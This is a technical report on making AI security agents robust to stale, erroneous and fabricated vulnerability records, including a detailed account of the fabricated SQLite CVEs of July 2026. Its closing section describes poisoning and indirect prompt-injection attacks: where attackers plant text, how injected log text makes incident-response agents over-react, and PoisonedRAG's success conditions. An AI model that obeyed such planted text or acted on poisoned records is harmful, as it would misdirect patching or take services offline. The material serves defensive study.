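Most of the gain in correctness came from better retrieval, which raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.28 to 0.83 without any preference training. The basic search had found almost none of the relevant text. Preference training may have added up to 0.05, but the model changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The gain in faithfulness has the same problem, and GPT-4o-mini had already scored 0.70 for faithfulness with basic retrieval. A fairer test would compare the same Mistral model before and after training, with the improved retrieval both times.

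The measures also give wrong answers rather too much credit. On a third measure, similarity to the reference answer, models without retrieval scored about 0.8 despite getting most of the facts wrong. A wrong version number can leave a server open to attack, but it changes very little of a sentence and so has little effect on the similarity score.

A more basic limitation is that the newer text is correct in every pair, so a model that had learned to weigh evidence would score no better than one that had learned to favor whatever is newer. GitLab's page on the rejected identifier CVE-2025-66478, for example, is newer than the rejection, so a model that always favors the latest date would use it over the CVE list. An attacker could exploit such a model by publishing false text with a recent date.

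### Contradictory evidence in threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, and its sources contradict one another more often than CVE records do. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested general models such as GPT-5 and models specialised in security on four benchmarks and a collection of real threat data, then sorted the failures by cause. Over two rounds, four models proposed a cause for each failure, and people decided the cases where the votes differed or changed.

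Two of the causes involve conflicting evidence. In a temporal contradiction, old and recent evidence disagree. For example, a model attributed the 2023 attacks on the file transfer product MOVEit to a group called Silence because of a tool it associated with that group, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. In the other case, sources conflict regardless of their dates. After attacks on Microsoft Exchange in 2021, some advisories described the patches as a complete remedy, while others warned that attackers' backdoors could remain on a patched server.

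Meng and colleagues tested fixes at two stages. The failure rates in the table are percentages of the whole dataset, and one case can have several causes.

| Cause | Models | No fix | Retrieval fixes | Answering fixes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contradiction | General | 17.53 | 4.25 | 10.45 | 2.55 |
| Temporal contradiction | Security | 9.66 | 2.15 | 6.89 | 1.55 |
| Conflicting reports | General | 25.44 | 6.82 | 14.56 | 4.15 |
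| Conflicting reports | Security | 18.77 | 5.12 | 10.45 | 3.45 |

For temporal contradictions, the retrieval fix ranks recent and corroborated evidence higher, puts it in chronological order and labels each item with its date. The model then uses the newer evidence unless it is clearly weaker. If neither the newer nor the older evidence is clearly better, the model presents both with their dates and explains the conflict. This is safer than always using the newer text, although the model still has to determine which evidence is weaker.

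When reports conflict, the system groups passages that agree with each other instead of giving the model a mixed list. The model must then summarise the disagreement and either choose a side and give a reason, or decline to answer and list the evidence that would settle it.

Fixes to retrieval removed more of these failures than fixes to answering in every row, which supports cleaning up the input before relying on the model's judgement. The exact rates may not carry over to CVE lookups, since many of the tasks involved identifying attackers or predicting their next steps. Chronological order also needs testing, because in HoH it helped Qwen but hurt Llama 70B.

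Meng and colleagues also propose a consistency check that alters details such as dates and flags any conclusion that changes. This makes sense for deciding who carried out an attack, but it is unsuitable for detecting stale knowledge, because the answer to "which version is fixed?" should change if the dates of two conflicting advisories are swapped.

### When the agent's own notes are out of date

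*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect when a stored memory is no longer valid. Each of the 400 scenarios contains a later remark that makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, then asks for help with commuting. The best model answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. The models often retrieved the new information but did not act on it.

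The scenarios come from everyday life, but the BeyondTrust case has the same structure. The new catalog entry does not mention the agent's note or the patching order that the agent based on it. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may score higher.

Listing the records behind each note helps only with that note. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a graph that also links saved memories to one another, so new evidence can invalidate a memory and whatever depends on it. The graph keeps old memories as history because they can still be useful.

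The BeyondTrust note depends on the flaw's absence from the KEV catalog, so the agent should also save which catalogs it checked and when. If an entry for CVE-2026-1731 later appears, ordinary code can then invalidate the note, the flaw's place in the queue and any ticket with a later deadline, without asking a model whether the entry matters.

### How old a record may safely be

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month from January to August 2026, up from an average of 10.5 a month the year before. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, rose only from 8 to 11 a month (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public, the kind a vulnerability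 memory can warn about.

In the BeyondTrust case, Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups do so within seven days. An agent that checked on the day of disclosure and again a week later could have missed the start of all six campaigns.

Other recent figures point to short delays. Rapid7, a security company, found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and in the fastest case within 35 minutes (Lagonsin, 2026, *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*). The 91% presumably covers only vulnerabilities that CrowdStrike saw attackers exploit, since most are never exploited.

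However, some measures are stable or improving. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that 23.43% of the exploited vulnerabilities it tracked in the first half of 2026 were attacked on or before the day their CVE records were published, down from 28.93% in 2025. Even a memory perfectly synchronised with CVE records gives no advance warning of these attacks. About 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of publication, and that number has stayed steady while the number of CVE records has grown.

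Old vulnerabilities remain dangerous too. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days between publication and listing for 1,656 flaws in the KEV catalog. Only 23% were listed within a week of publication, and 47% took more than a year. These figures don't necessarily contradict Rapid7's 71%, since they cover the whole catalog rather than one quarter, and a listing can come long after the first attack. In the first week of September 2026, sensors still recorded attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018, according to Zero Day Clock.

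A vulnerability's age is therefore a poor guide to whether its record is safe to use, which depends on how long ago the system checked the record. Google's count of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month comes to about 0.6 a day, and Zero Day Clock's broader count of new catalog listings comes to 2.8. If an agent had saved a "not exploited" note for every CVE record, between 1 and 3 of the notes would be wrong after a day, and 4 to 19 after a week. Few of these flaws would affect any one company, but those few are the ones it most needs to patch.

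The right limit depends on the type of statement. These limits are a matter of judgement, but they are cheap to apply because each check is a lookup in the company's own store:

| Saved statement | When to check it again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not known to be exploited | At every use | Can become false within hours |
| Known to be exploited | Only if the source withdraws it | Later events cannot undo an attack |
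| Affected and fixed versions | Before any decision to patch or not to patch | A correction can make an earlier patch insufficient |
| Severity score | When the score decides a priority, otherwise weekly | Scores change, but usually with less urgency |
| Weakness type | When the record changes | Rarely affects an urgent decision |

Even a fresh check can miss recent attacks, because CISA may list a flaw days after they begin.

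### A test for stale answers

A builder can measure these failures with a few hundred questions about real CVE records. The test needs a separate copy of the store because some of the records in that copy will be false.

1. Sort the questions by date. One group should cover records from before the model's knowledge cutoff that have not changed, and another should cover records from before the cutoff that changed after it. A third group should cover records published after the cutoff. The Git history of the CVE list supplies the old and new text. If only the second group has many errors, old training data or old versions are the likely cause.
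2. Change some records on purpose. If the real fixed version is 4.3, the test copy might give 4.8 in both the CVE record and the supplier's advisory. The model cannot have learned 4.8 in training, so an answer of 4.3 shows that it did not use the record.
3. Add some newer documents that are wrong, such as an aggregator's page with today's date and last year's fixed version. The correct answer is still the supplier's. This catches a model that trusts whatever is newest, which the CRVA-TGRAG experiment could not do.
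4. Remove some records completely, so that the correct response is to say that the store has no answer.
5. Run the questions with the current record alone, with old and current versions in both orders, and with an outdated agent note.

The wording of the question also matters. Chao and colleagues used three kinds of question that suit vulnerability data. A direct question would be whether CVE-2026-1731 is in the KEV catalog. A question with a false premise would be whether the patch can wait until next quarter, since nobody is exploiting the flaw. A practical task would be to rank five flaws for tonight's patching, with no mention of exploitation in the prompt. An agent that passes only the direct question may still leave the flaw unpatched.

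HoH's scoring gives 0 to every admission of uncertainty, whether or not the answer was available. For a vulnerability memory, it is better to separate these cases:

| Does the input contain the current answer? | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The current value | Correct |
| Yes | A value that used to be correct | Outdated |
| Yes | "Unknown" | Missing |
| Yes | Any other value | Wrong |
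| No | "Unknown" | Correctly withheld |
| No | Any definite value | Unsupported |

Code can grade answers about versions, severity scores and catalog status by exact comparison. The practical tasks need a person or a second model to judge the answers. In STALE, the judge model agreed with people 95.8% of the time.

Suppose two systems each answer 240 questions for which the current answer is available and 60 for which it is not:

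| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 204 of 240 (85%) | 216 of 240 (90%) |
| Outdated | 12 of 240 (5%) | 24 of 240 (10%) |
| Missing | 24 of 240 (10%) | 0 of 240 |
| Correctly withheld | 54 of 60 (90%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

System B gives more correct answers when the information is available, so it would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. But it also gives twice as many outdated answers and answers 48 questions without support, compared with 6 for System A. An analyst who checks every source might accept System B. For an agent that patches servers without supervision, System A is safer, because an "unknown" answer can send the case to a person.

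With 12 outdated answers out of 240, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 8.5%, so small differences between measured rates could easily be due to chance.

The builder should repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the search, using newly changed records each time. A newer model may have learned last quarter's corrections in training, and could then answer those questions correctly without using the store.

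## Screening out false and erroneous records

A system that always gives the current value will also repeat any mistake in that value. Most mistakes in vulnerability data are ordinary, such as a wrong version or a score based on too little information. Fabricated records are much rarer, but in July 2026 a batch of them stayed on the CVE list for almost four days, during which several databases added detail to them.

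### Ordinary errors

The share of CVE records with errors depends on what counts as an error. The 3.58% that CNAs rejected in 2025 includes duplicates and excludes unnoticed mistakes.

A fuller count is possible for SQLite, a small database engine built into phones, browsers and many other programs, because its developers keep a table of CVE records that mention it, with a verdict on each. Apart from six fabricated records, the version of 1 August 2026 lists 48 identifiers. Nine of these are for flaws in other software, such as a web calendar that uses SQLite and a Java library with SQLite in its name, so a tool that matched records on the word "SQLite" would be wrong about nearly one in five. The developers call one other record "misinformation", and three more affect only the command-line tool or its extensions. Four pairs of identifiers each describe a single problem. The developers are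 judging their own code, and one product is not a fair sample of the CVE list, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

Severity scores often conflict because the scorers have different information. The NVD publishes comparisons of CNAs' scores with its own. For CVE-2026-4538, the two agree on five of the eight metrics used to calculate the score. The CNA rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while the NVD rated all three as high, commenting that no limiting factors were listed. The CNA's score is 5.3 and the NVD's is 7.8, so a filter for scores of at least 7 would include or omit the flaw depending on the source. The NVD's higher score is based on the lack of any stated limit to the harm, which is weaker support than evidence of great harm.

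*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected CNAs' explanations for such differences, including thin descriptions, mistakes in the submitted data, and the NVD's lack of access to exploit code. Some CNAs also score lower because they ship their software with safer default settings than the original project does. One CNA suggested relying on CNAs' scores because the NVD handles too many records to validate each in depth. That CNA isn't impartial, but its argument is sound when a CNA scores flaws in its own products.

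Later additions can make a record worse. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) found that which CNA assigned a record was the strongest predictor of whether its weakness type was right. CVE-2024-42477 correctly listed an out-of-bounds read at publication, but enrichment later added a memory leak that the evidence does not support. In CVE-2024-25639, the NVD added a command injection label, which remains beside the CNA's correct label, cross-site scripting. The NVD's change history shows who added each label, but a company that imports only the current state loses this. The store should save the supplier of every label so a system can show an analyst the CNA's label first.

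Some records have only placeholders in required fields. CIRCL's copy of a record that MITRE issued for a real flaw in SQLite's zipfile extension lists "n/a" for vendor, product and version, although the description says that version 3.51.1 and earlier are affected. A commenter in Hipp's *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026), a thread on the SQLite forum, complained that MITRE often fills these fields with "n/a". An import script can use a model to extract the product and version from the description, as long as the script labels them as inferred.

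### Several flaws under one identifier

The CVE Program's principle is one identifier for each vulnerability, but some CNAs now group several flaws in one record. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), staff told the board on 5 August that a CNA had defended the practice, citing rising volume and efficiency. Board members replied that security tools need to identify each vulnerability separately.

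The minutes do not name the CNA. In the same month, four advisories from the network equipment maker Cisco contained 21 identifiers, five of them scored 10.0. According to a blog post from the company Everywan, none of the 21 stood for a single bug.

Suppose one identifier covers flaw A, fixed in version 4.1, and flaw B, fixed in 4.2, and attackers exploit only B. A scanner that tests only for A will pass a server running 4.1. An agent that reads the result may close the ticket for the whole identifier, and an entry in the KEV catalog would not show which flaw the attackers use. The safest rule for a bundled record is to treat a system as vulnerable until it runs the highest fixed version listed, and never to close a ticket because a test for one flaw came back negative.

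In August the board agreed to start adding explanatory notes to bundled records, worded so as not to discourage patching. The CVE Program's minutes for the board's 2 September meeting list plans to replace "SHOULD" with "MUST" in the relevant rules, review known bundled records, and set up penalties, up to removal from the programme, for CNAs that do not comply. The rule change still needed a vote. Even if it passes, an import script must still handle the existing records, so it should save the notes and flag the identifiers that carry them.

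### The SQLite records, day by day

In July 2026 a new GitHub account, programmervuln, published 55 vulnerability advisories. Many were about SQLite, and others were about the image library libraw and the audio library ESP32-audioI2S. The SQLite advisories typically claimed a use-after-free, a bug in which a program releases memory and then keeps using it. Such bugs can let an attacker crash a program, read its memory or sometimes run code. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) shows that MITRE had reserved identifiers for at least some of the advisories on 7 June.

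MITRE published the first records on Monday 27 July. An automatic job created Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026) at 16:01 UTC, and the NVD had its copy 16 minutes later. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) showed no NIST assessment at that point. CISA's data came next. The history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 and the judgements that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, and that proof-of-concept code existed.

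On Tuesday 28 July, Vipul Nair of Red Hat opened tickets for two of the records with Fedora, a Linux distribution that ships SQLite. Fedora's maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, closed both that afternoon. In the ticket *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (Nair, 2026), less than five hours after Nair opened it, Khartskhaev called them "completely bogus reports" and said he had no idea how they had become CVEs. But his conclusion stayed in Fedora's tracker, and the CVE records did not change.

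On the morning of Wednesday 29 July, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre issued an advisory, *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in SQLite door SQLite Consortium* (2026), saying that SQLite had released updates to fix CVE-2026-51302, a flaw that did not exist. Red Hat's score for the same record was 10.0. That afternoon Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, wrote on the project's forum that security analysts had been emailing him about fictitious CVEs since the morning. There were dozens, and a random sample had turned up no valid ones. By that evening NIST had analysed CVE-2026-51296 and added SQLite 3.41.0 as the affected product, according to the copy of the record in Akaoma's *CVE-2026-51296 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026).

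On **Thursday 30 July**, the security company JFrog published *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), which reported that 54 of the 55 advisories were fabricated and that the other described a real bug with unverified details. Red Hat had lowered its score from 10.0 to 7.6 overnight. More of the batch was still arriving on the CVE list. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* gives 30 July as the publication date for that record and four others.

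MITRE rejected the records at 14:34 UTC on Friday 31 July, explaining that further investigation had shown no security issue. The NVD followed within 45 minutes. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, told a security mailing list that MITRE seemed to have rejected all of them.

Berger gives case-by-case evidence for six of the records:

| Record | Score | What contradicts it | Result of the supplied exploit code |
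|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The function it blames did not exist in version 3.41 | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The release said to contain the fix made no change to the file | Invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines are a comment and an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The function it blames did not exist in version 3.41.0 | Stopped with a JSON error |
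| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines lie beyond the end of the file | Stopped with a JSON error |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function call it describes has the wrong number of arguments | Ran normally |

The evidence for these six is very strong. Berger gives less detail on the other 48, so the total of 54 depends more on trusting JFrog, though MITRE's rejections and Hipp's sample also support it.

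The motive is unknown. One possible explanation is that bug hunters gain prestige, and sometimes money, from the number and severity of the CVEs they write, according to SQLite's developers. Another is that someone trusted a model's output and submitted it without checking it.

Some copies outlived the rejection:

| Copy | Date of the copy | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) | 1 August | High severity, version 3.41.0 affected, no mention of the rejection |
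| SUSE's status for CVE-2026-51297, as saved by CIRCL | 1 August | Severity "important", status "interim" |
| NCSC-NL's advisory, second version | 3 August | Text struck through and the flaw called a probable hallucination, but the data fields still read "known affected" and 10.0 |
| Red Hat's status for CVE-2026-51297, as saved by CIRCL | 4 August | 107 products listed as not affected |

The Dutch advisory is the most instructive for anyone writing an import script. A person who opens it sees at once that the centre withdrew it, but a script that reads the product status and score, as the format is designed to allow, would record a critical flaw in SQLite. Wiz's page, which is labelled as AI-generated, correctly reports the rejection but also repeats a claim that SQLite fixed the flaw in version 3.41.1 on 2 May 2026. SQLite had released version 3.42.0 three years before that date.

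### Why nothing stopped them

MITRE's public form lets anyone submit a description and propose a score without real proof of identity. CISA, NIST and Red Hat then each added something to the records, but the process did not require any of them to run the exploit code or open the source file. Berger and The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* partly blame NIST's reduced enrichment. That explanation does not fit CVE-2026-51296 very well, because NIST analysed the record within about two days and passed it. An analyst working from public references can do little more than classify a false advisory.

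The records also looked better supported than they were. Berger wrote that the NVD rated them critical and that CISA agreed. But the score for CVE-2026-51296 in Akaoma's copy of the NVD data carries CISA's identifier, and the 9.8 for CVE-2026-51302 appears in OpenCVE's history together with CISA's other judgements. The two ratings were probably a single CISA score shown in two places. A memory that counted sources would have counted that score twice, which is another reason to store the supplier of each field.

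Hipp complained that MITRE accepts a CVE "from anybody at any time, without any kind of validation" but demands validation before it takes one down. He said that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers about the batch, and that it took the records down because others pressured it, since it ignores what the developers say.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explained that MITRE and most CNAs that number flaws in other people's code trust the requester to have verified the report. They often lack the money to verify it themselves, or the software and equipment needed to reproduce the problem. If they had to reproduce every flaw in every router and industrial controller, they would publish very few records, and many genuine flaws would not get CVE numbers.

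This is a good reason not to reproduce reports, but it does not justify skipping easier steps, such as notifying the supplier, which the programme's rules call for. Emailing SQLite or counting the lines in a public source file would have taken little effort. One forum commenter described MITRE as a librarian that only files what others say. Another correctly replied that MITRE had issued these identifiers as an ordinary CNA and was therefore responsible for the records.

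A project can take control of the CVE records for its own code by becoming a CNA, as the file transfer tool curl has done. Hipp looked at the instructions and declined because of the amount of process involved. Third parties will therefore keep issuing CVE records for SQLite, as they do for most small projects, and a company that uses such software has to do some checking of its own.

### An admission check

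JFrog's researchers read the source code of the versions named in the records, built those versions in isolated containers, ran the supplied exploit code under a tool that detects memory errors, and compared the records' metadata across databases. A company can turn these steps into a check that a record must pass before an AI system may act on it. CVE-2026-51296 is a good example because JFrog, Fedora's maintainer and Red Hat's security team have all examined it.

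Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51296* (2026) shows that the record, as first published, had "n/a" for vendor, product and version. According to the record's description, the function jsonRemoveFunc in SQLite 3.41 frees an object at line 3555 and uses it again at line 3575.

| Step | Question | Result for CVE-2026-51296 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplier | Did the supplier issue or confirm the record? | No. MITRE issued it, and its source was the new GitHub account |
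| 2. Code | Do the file, function and lines exist in the named version? | The function exists, but the file has only 2,706 lines |
| 3. Other versions | Do the cited lines fit a different release? | They exist in version 3.53.4 |
| 4. Mechanism | Does the code there contain the claimed fault? | No. The function returns directly after each release of the object |
| 5. Fix | Did the release said to contain the fix change this code? | The description names no fix |
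| 6. Reproduction | Does the exploit code cause a memory error in a test build? | No. It stops with a JSON error |

The third step is easy to leave out. JFrog looked for the lines in version 3.41.0 and correctly reported that they were not there. Khartskhaev also checked the newest release and found code at those exact line numbers, so he concluded that the record's author had meant 3.53.4. The code he quoted appears to come from a function that inserts JSON values, whereas the function named in the record removes them. If that code had contained a real bug, anyone who stopped after the second step would have rejected a genuine flaw because of a wrong version number, which is among the most common ordinary errors.

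The check should have three outcomes. It admits a record at once if the supplier has issued or confirmed it. It puts a record on hold if the record fails the second step, and marks it as contradicted, with the evidence attached, if the record also fails the fourth and sixth. A record on hold stays in the store, and a lookup by its identifier returns it with a warning, but no agent may open a ticket or change code because of it. The hold ends when the supplier confirms the record or the KEV catalog lists it.

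The first step has to come before the others. No genuine exploit for React2Shell was public for the first day after Meta published it, so a check that began by running exploit code would have held back one of the most urgent records of the year. The first step admits the record immediately because Meta makes React.

Nobody can do all this for 574 new records a day, and few companies need to. The later steps matter only for a record that comes from someone other than the supplier, concerns software the company runs, and is about to trigger action. A company that uses SQLite would have had several dozen such records in the last week of July, all from one GitHub account, and could have put them all on hold after examining two or three.

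### Which steps a model can run

Much of this work needs no judgement, because a model can extract the product, version, file, function and line numbers from the description and ordinary code can compare them with the source. Of the six records in JFrog's analysis, five contradict the source code in ways a script could detect: a missing function in two cases, lines beyond the end of the file, an unchanged file in the supposed fix, and a wrong number of arguments. For the sixth, CVE-2026-51300, someone has to read the cited lines to see that they are unrelated to the claim. The share of records that a script can catch will probably fall, because a fabricator who checks the line numbers before writing would pass all five comparisons.

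Reading the mechanism is the step where a model could save the most time. According to Hipp, the Linux company SUSE told him that it had run many of the CVEs through Anthropic's model Claude, which classified them as fabricated. That was correct, but the account is second-hand. It also doesn't show how Claude would have classified an equal number of genuine records, which matters because a model that called every SQLite report fabricated would have been right about these CVEs too.

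Models also err in the other direction and report vulnerabilities that don't exist. *AI in Vulnerability Discovery* (Cashdollar and Lefton, 2026) shows an example in which Claude Code examined a network camera's firmware and reported a command injection with a score of 9.8. The input is an integer, so an attacker cannot put a command in it. Judgements about what counts as a vulnerability vary too. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings from its bug-hunting project are true positives, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 as vulnerabilities. The two figures are compatible if many of the 19 were real bugs without security consequences, but a company that relies on a model's verdict needs to know whether it means that a bug is real or that the bug is a vulnerability.

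A model can also build the software and run the exploit code, but because that code comes from a stranger, it should do so in a container with no network access or credentials. It should be given the source files for the version named in the record so that it doesn't rely on its memory of them. If the model and the scripts give different results, a person should decide.

AI authorship is a poor reason to reject a record. JFrog's weakest evidence against the advisories was that GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, had flagged them. In a conversation that Willison (2026) quoted in April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, said that obviously wrong AI reports had given way to good ones a month earlier. Voss, in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*, describes a similar change at SQLite in 2026. After version 3.53.0 appeared in April, the project received a rush of AI-aided bug reports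 and issued three patch releases, the last of them mostly for bugs that AI had found. A filter against AI-written text would have blocked the reports of those bugs along with the fabrications.

### Genuine records that the check would hold back

For SQLite, a CVE's absence from the supplier's own list does not reliably indicate a false record, although it is a common warning sign and one of Berger's red flags. On 28 July, the day after MITRE published the first false records, Mageia's *Updated sqlite3 packages fix security vulnerabilities* (2026) announced fixes for CVE-2026-50812 and CVE-2026-50813, two genuine flaws in SQLite's session extension. Neither appears in SQLite's table of 1 August. SQLite's developers do not track CVEs, often hear of one long after they have fixed the bug, and ask users to tell them about any that are missing.

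Those two records might fail the reproduction step as well, because the session extension is present only if someone compiles SQLite with a particular option. Several older entries in the table have similar conditions:

- CVE-2020-11656 affects only debugging builds.
- CVE-2021-20227 cannot be detected without a tool that watches memory.
- CVE-2022-35737 requires an input of more than two billion bytes.
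- CVE-2019-19317 describes a bug in a development version that never reached a release, so the code may be missing from every version a script would download.

A failed reproduction should count against a record only if the test build had the right options, and the check should log which options the build used.

Empty product fields are another unreliable warning sign, because they appear in the false records but also in MITRE's record for the genuine zipfile flaw. For commercial software and hardware, most of the check cannot run because the company has no source code to read. The system has to treat "not testable" as a separate result from "failed". Otherwise it would hold back a large share of the CVE list only because vendors keep their code private.

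When false records are rare, even a fairly accurate check will hold more genuine records than false ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are false, and the check holds 9 of them along with 5% of the genuine ones. It then holds about 59 records, of which about 50 are genuine. In this example, deleting the held records would do more harm than having no check, since each of the 50 might describe a flaw that the company needs to patch. A person should review held records within a day or so, starting with those that affect internet-facing servers.

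A builder can find the real rates using SQLite's table, which contains the six fabricated records and 35 identifiers that the developers link to a fix, all for public code with a full history. Running the check on all 41 would show how many fabrications and how many genuine flaws it stops. The training data for models released since August may include the SQLite case, so the builder should add some newly invented records to the six.

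## Deliberate poisoning: where it enters and what the experiments found

Nobody has established whether whoever wrote the false SQLite records meant to deceive anyone. An attacker who wanted to mislead AI security systems could have used the same public form, or planted text in at least five other places that such systems read.

### Where an attacker can plant text

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
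|---|---|---|
| CVE record | A public web form, or control of a CNA | Until the CNA rejects the record, and longer in copies |
| Page that a record links to | Control of the page, or permission to comment on it | Until someone removes the text and the system fetches the page again |
| Community write-up | An account on a blog, forum or code-hosting site | Strongest in the first days, then weaker as reliable sources appear |
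| Search index | Write access to the company's store | Until someone finds the entry or rebuilds the index from its sources |
| Agent's saved notes | No direct access; the agent only has to read the attacker's text during a task | Across sessions, and the agent may copy the text into new notes |
| Training data | Text on the public web when the developer collects it | As long as the model is in use |

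Linked pages are easy to overlook because they can change while the CVE record stays the same. An import job that fetches changed records will not detect a new comment on a linked GitHub issue. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports Aikido Security's warning that text from issues, pull requests and commits flows directly into the input of coding agents, many of which can run commands. In tests, Aikido found the problem at five or more Fortune 500 companies.

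The search index is better protected, since an attacker needs an insider, a stolen account or a weakness in a supplier that hosts the store. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, lists poisoning embedding stores and hiding instructions in ordinary database entries among the attacks on agents that use databases.

Poisoned training data lasts longest, but the attacker has to wait for the next model and can't be sure its developer will include the text. A clean store also limits the damage, since old training data seldom overrode a current passage in the HoH experiment.

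### Hiding a flaw, inventing one, or giving the model orders

An attacker who wants to hide a real flaw can publish a claim that it is harmless, for example because a default setting already blocks the attack. If the system accepts the claim, it postpones the patch. Nothing visibly goes wrong, so nobody has a reason to investigate until someone breaks in.

An invented flaw wastes the defender's time, and does more harm if an agent responds by taking a healthy service offline. It can also hide a real flaw by pushing it down the patching queue. Exaggerated reports have a similar effect. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines models that score severity from bug bounty reports, which include the finder's account of the impact. Random scoring errors make a ranking gradually worse, but a consistent upward bias reorders the whole queue without any obvious sign of trouble.

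Text can carry hidden instructions without making a false statement about a vulnerability. A model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a record's description or a server log as an instruction from its user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) applies the idea to agents that test other machines for weaknesses. These agents read whatever the target server sends back and often have permission to run commands and change settings. Tools that only summarise alerts for analysts also read untrusted text, as Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* points out.

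The instructions can also exploit an agent's caution. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment* summarises tests of incident-response agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. Text planted in logs, alerts or phishing emails could make these agents over-react. If an agent is allowed to disconnect servers, over-reacting may cause the outage the attacker wanted.

Deliberate deception probably causes a small share of the errors these systems make today. In Meng and colleagues' study of threat intelligence, some failures occurred because attackers had deliberately reused technical traces associated with someone else. This affected 2.77% of the dataset for general models and 0.85% for security models. Ordinary conflicts between reports were far more common. However, the study covered past incidents, and an attacker who knows that a company relies on an AI system has more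 reason to target what that system reads.

### Fake threat reports

*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) warned, before today's language models existed, that attackers could post fake or contradictory reports on the open web, where security systems had begun to collect information automatically. It proposed checking new information with a reputation engine.

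In 2021, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues showed in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* that a language model could write fake threat reports. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 CVE records and 500 technical reports about attackers. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text to continue. For one CVE record, it named the right product but gave the wrong version and type of attack.

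Ten security professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each judged 28 genuine and 28 generated samples. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine samples (74%) as true. Ranade and colleagues give the overall accuracy as 36.8%, but these counts give 47.5%, about what guessing would achieve. The participants were not allowed to use a search engine, so the result shows that the fakes read like real reports, but not how many would have passed a quick check.

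The researchers also fed the fakes into a system that extracts facts from reports and stores them in a knowledge graph. Queries to the graph then returned wrong answers. Extraction removes the wording that might have made a reader suspicious and leaves a link that looks like any other in the graph.

### Retrieved and accepted

A convincing fake does nothing to a RAG system unless a search returns it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for an attack on a store of documents. The system must retrieve the planted text for the question the attacker cares about, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. The overall success rate is a product:

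share of answers affected = share in which the system retrieves the text × share of those in which the model follows it

In the experiments, the attacker could add texts to the store but could not read it or query the model. The attacker planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, about two in a million, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions on one standard dataset. The size of the store gave almost no protection because the model receives only the few texts that the search returns.

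The number of competing texts matters more. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. If a system retrieves five documents, all five can be planted. The paper also presents CorruptRAG, an attack meant to be more practical.

Zou and colleagues also compared false facts with hidden instructions. Earlier studies had detected injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms, but a false fact contains no instruction to detect. This difference is serious for vulnerability data because a wrong version number looks just like a correct one.

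The retrieval condition is also easier to meet for questions about vulnerabilities than for general questions. Analysts ask about flaws by identifier, and on the day of disclosure a store may hold only two or three texts that mention a given CVE. Looking up the exact identifier in official records avoids this problem for the record itself, but not for the write-ups and linked pages that an agent reads next.

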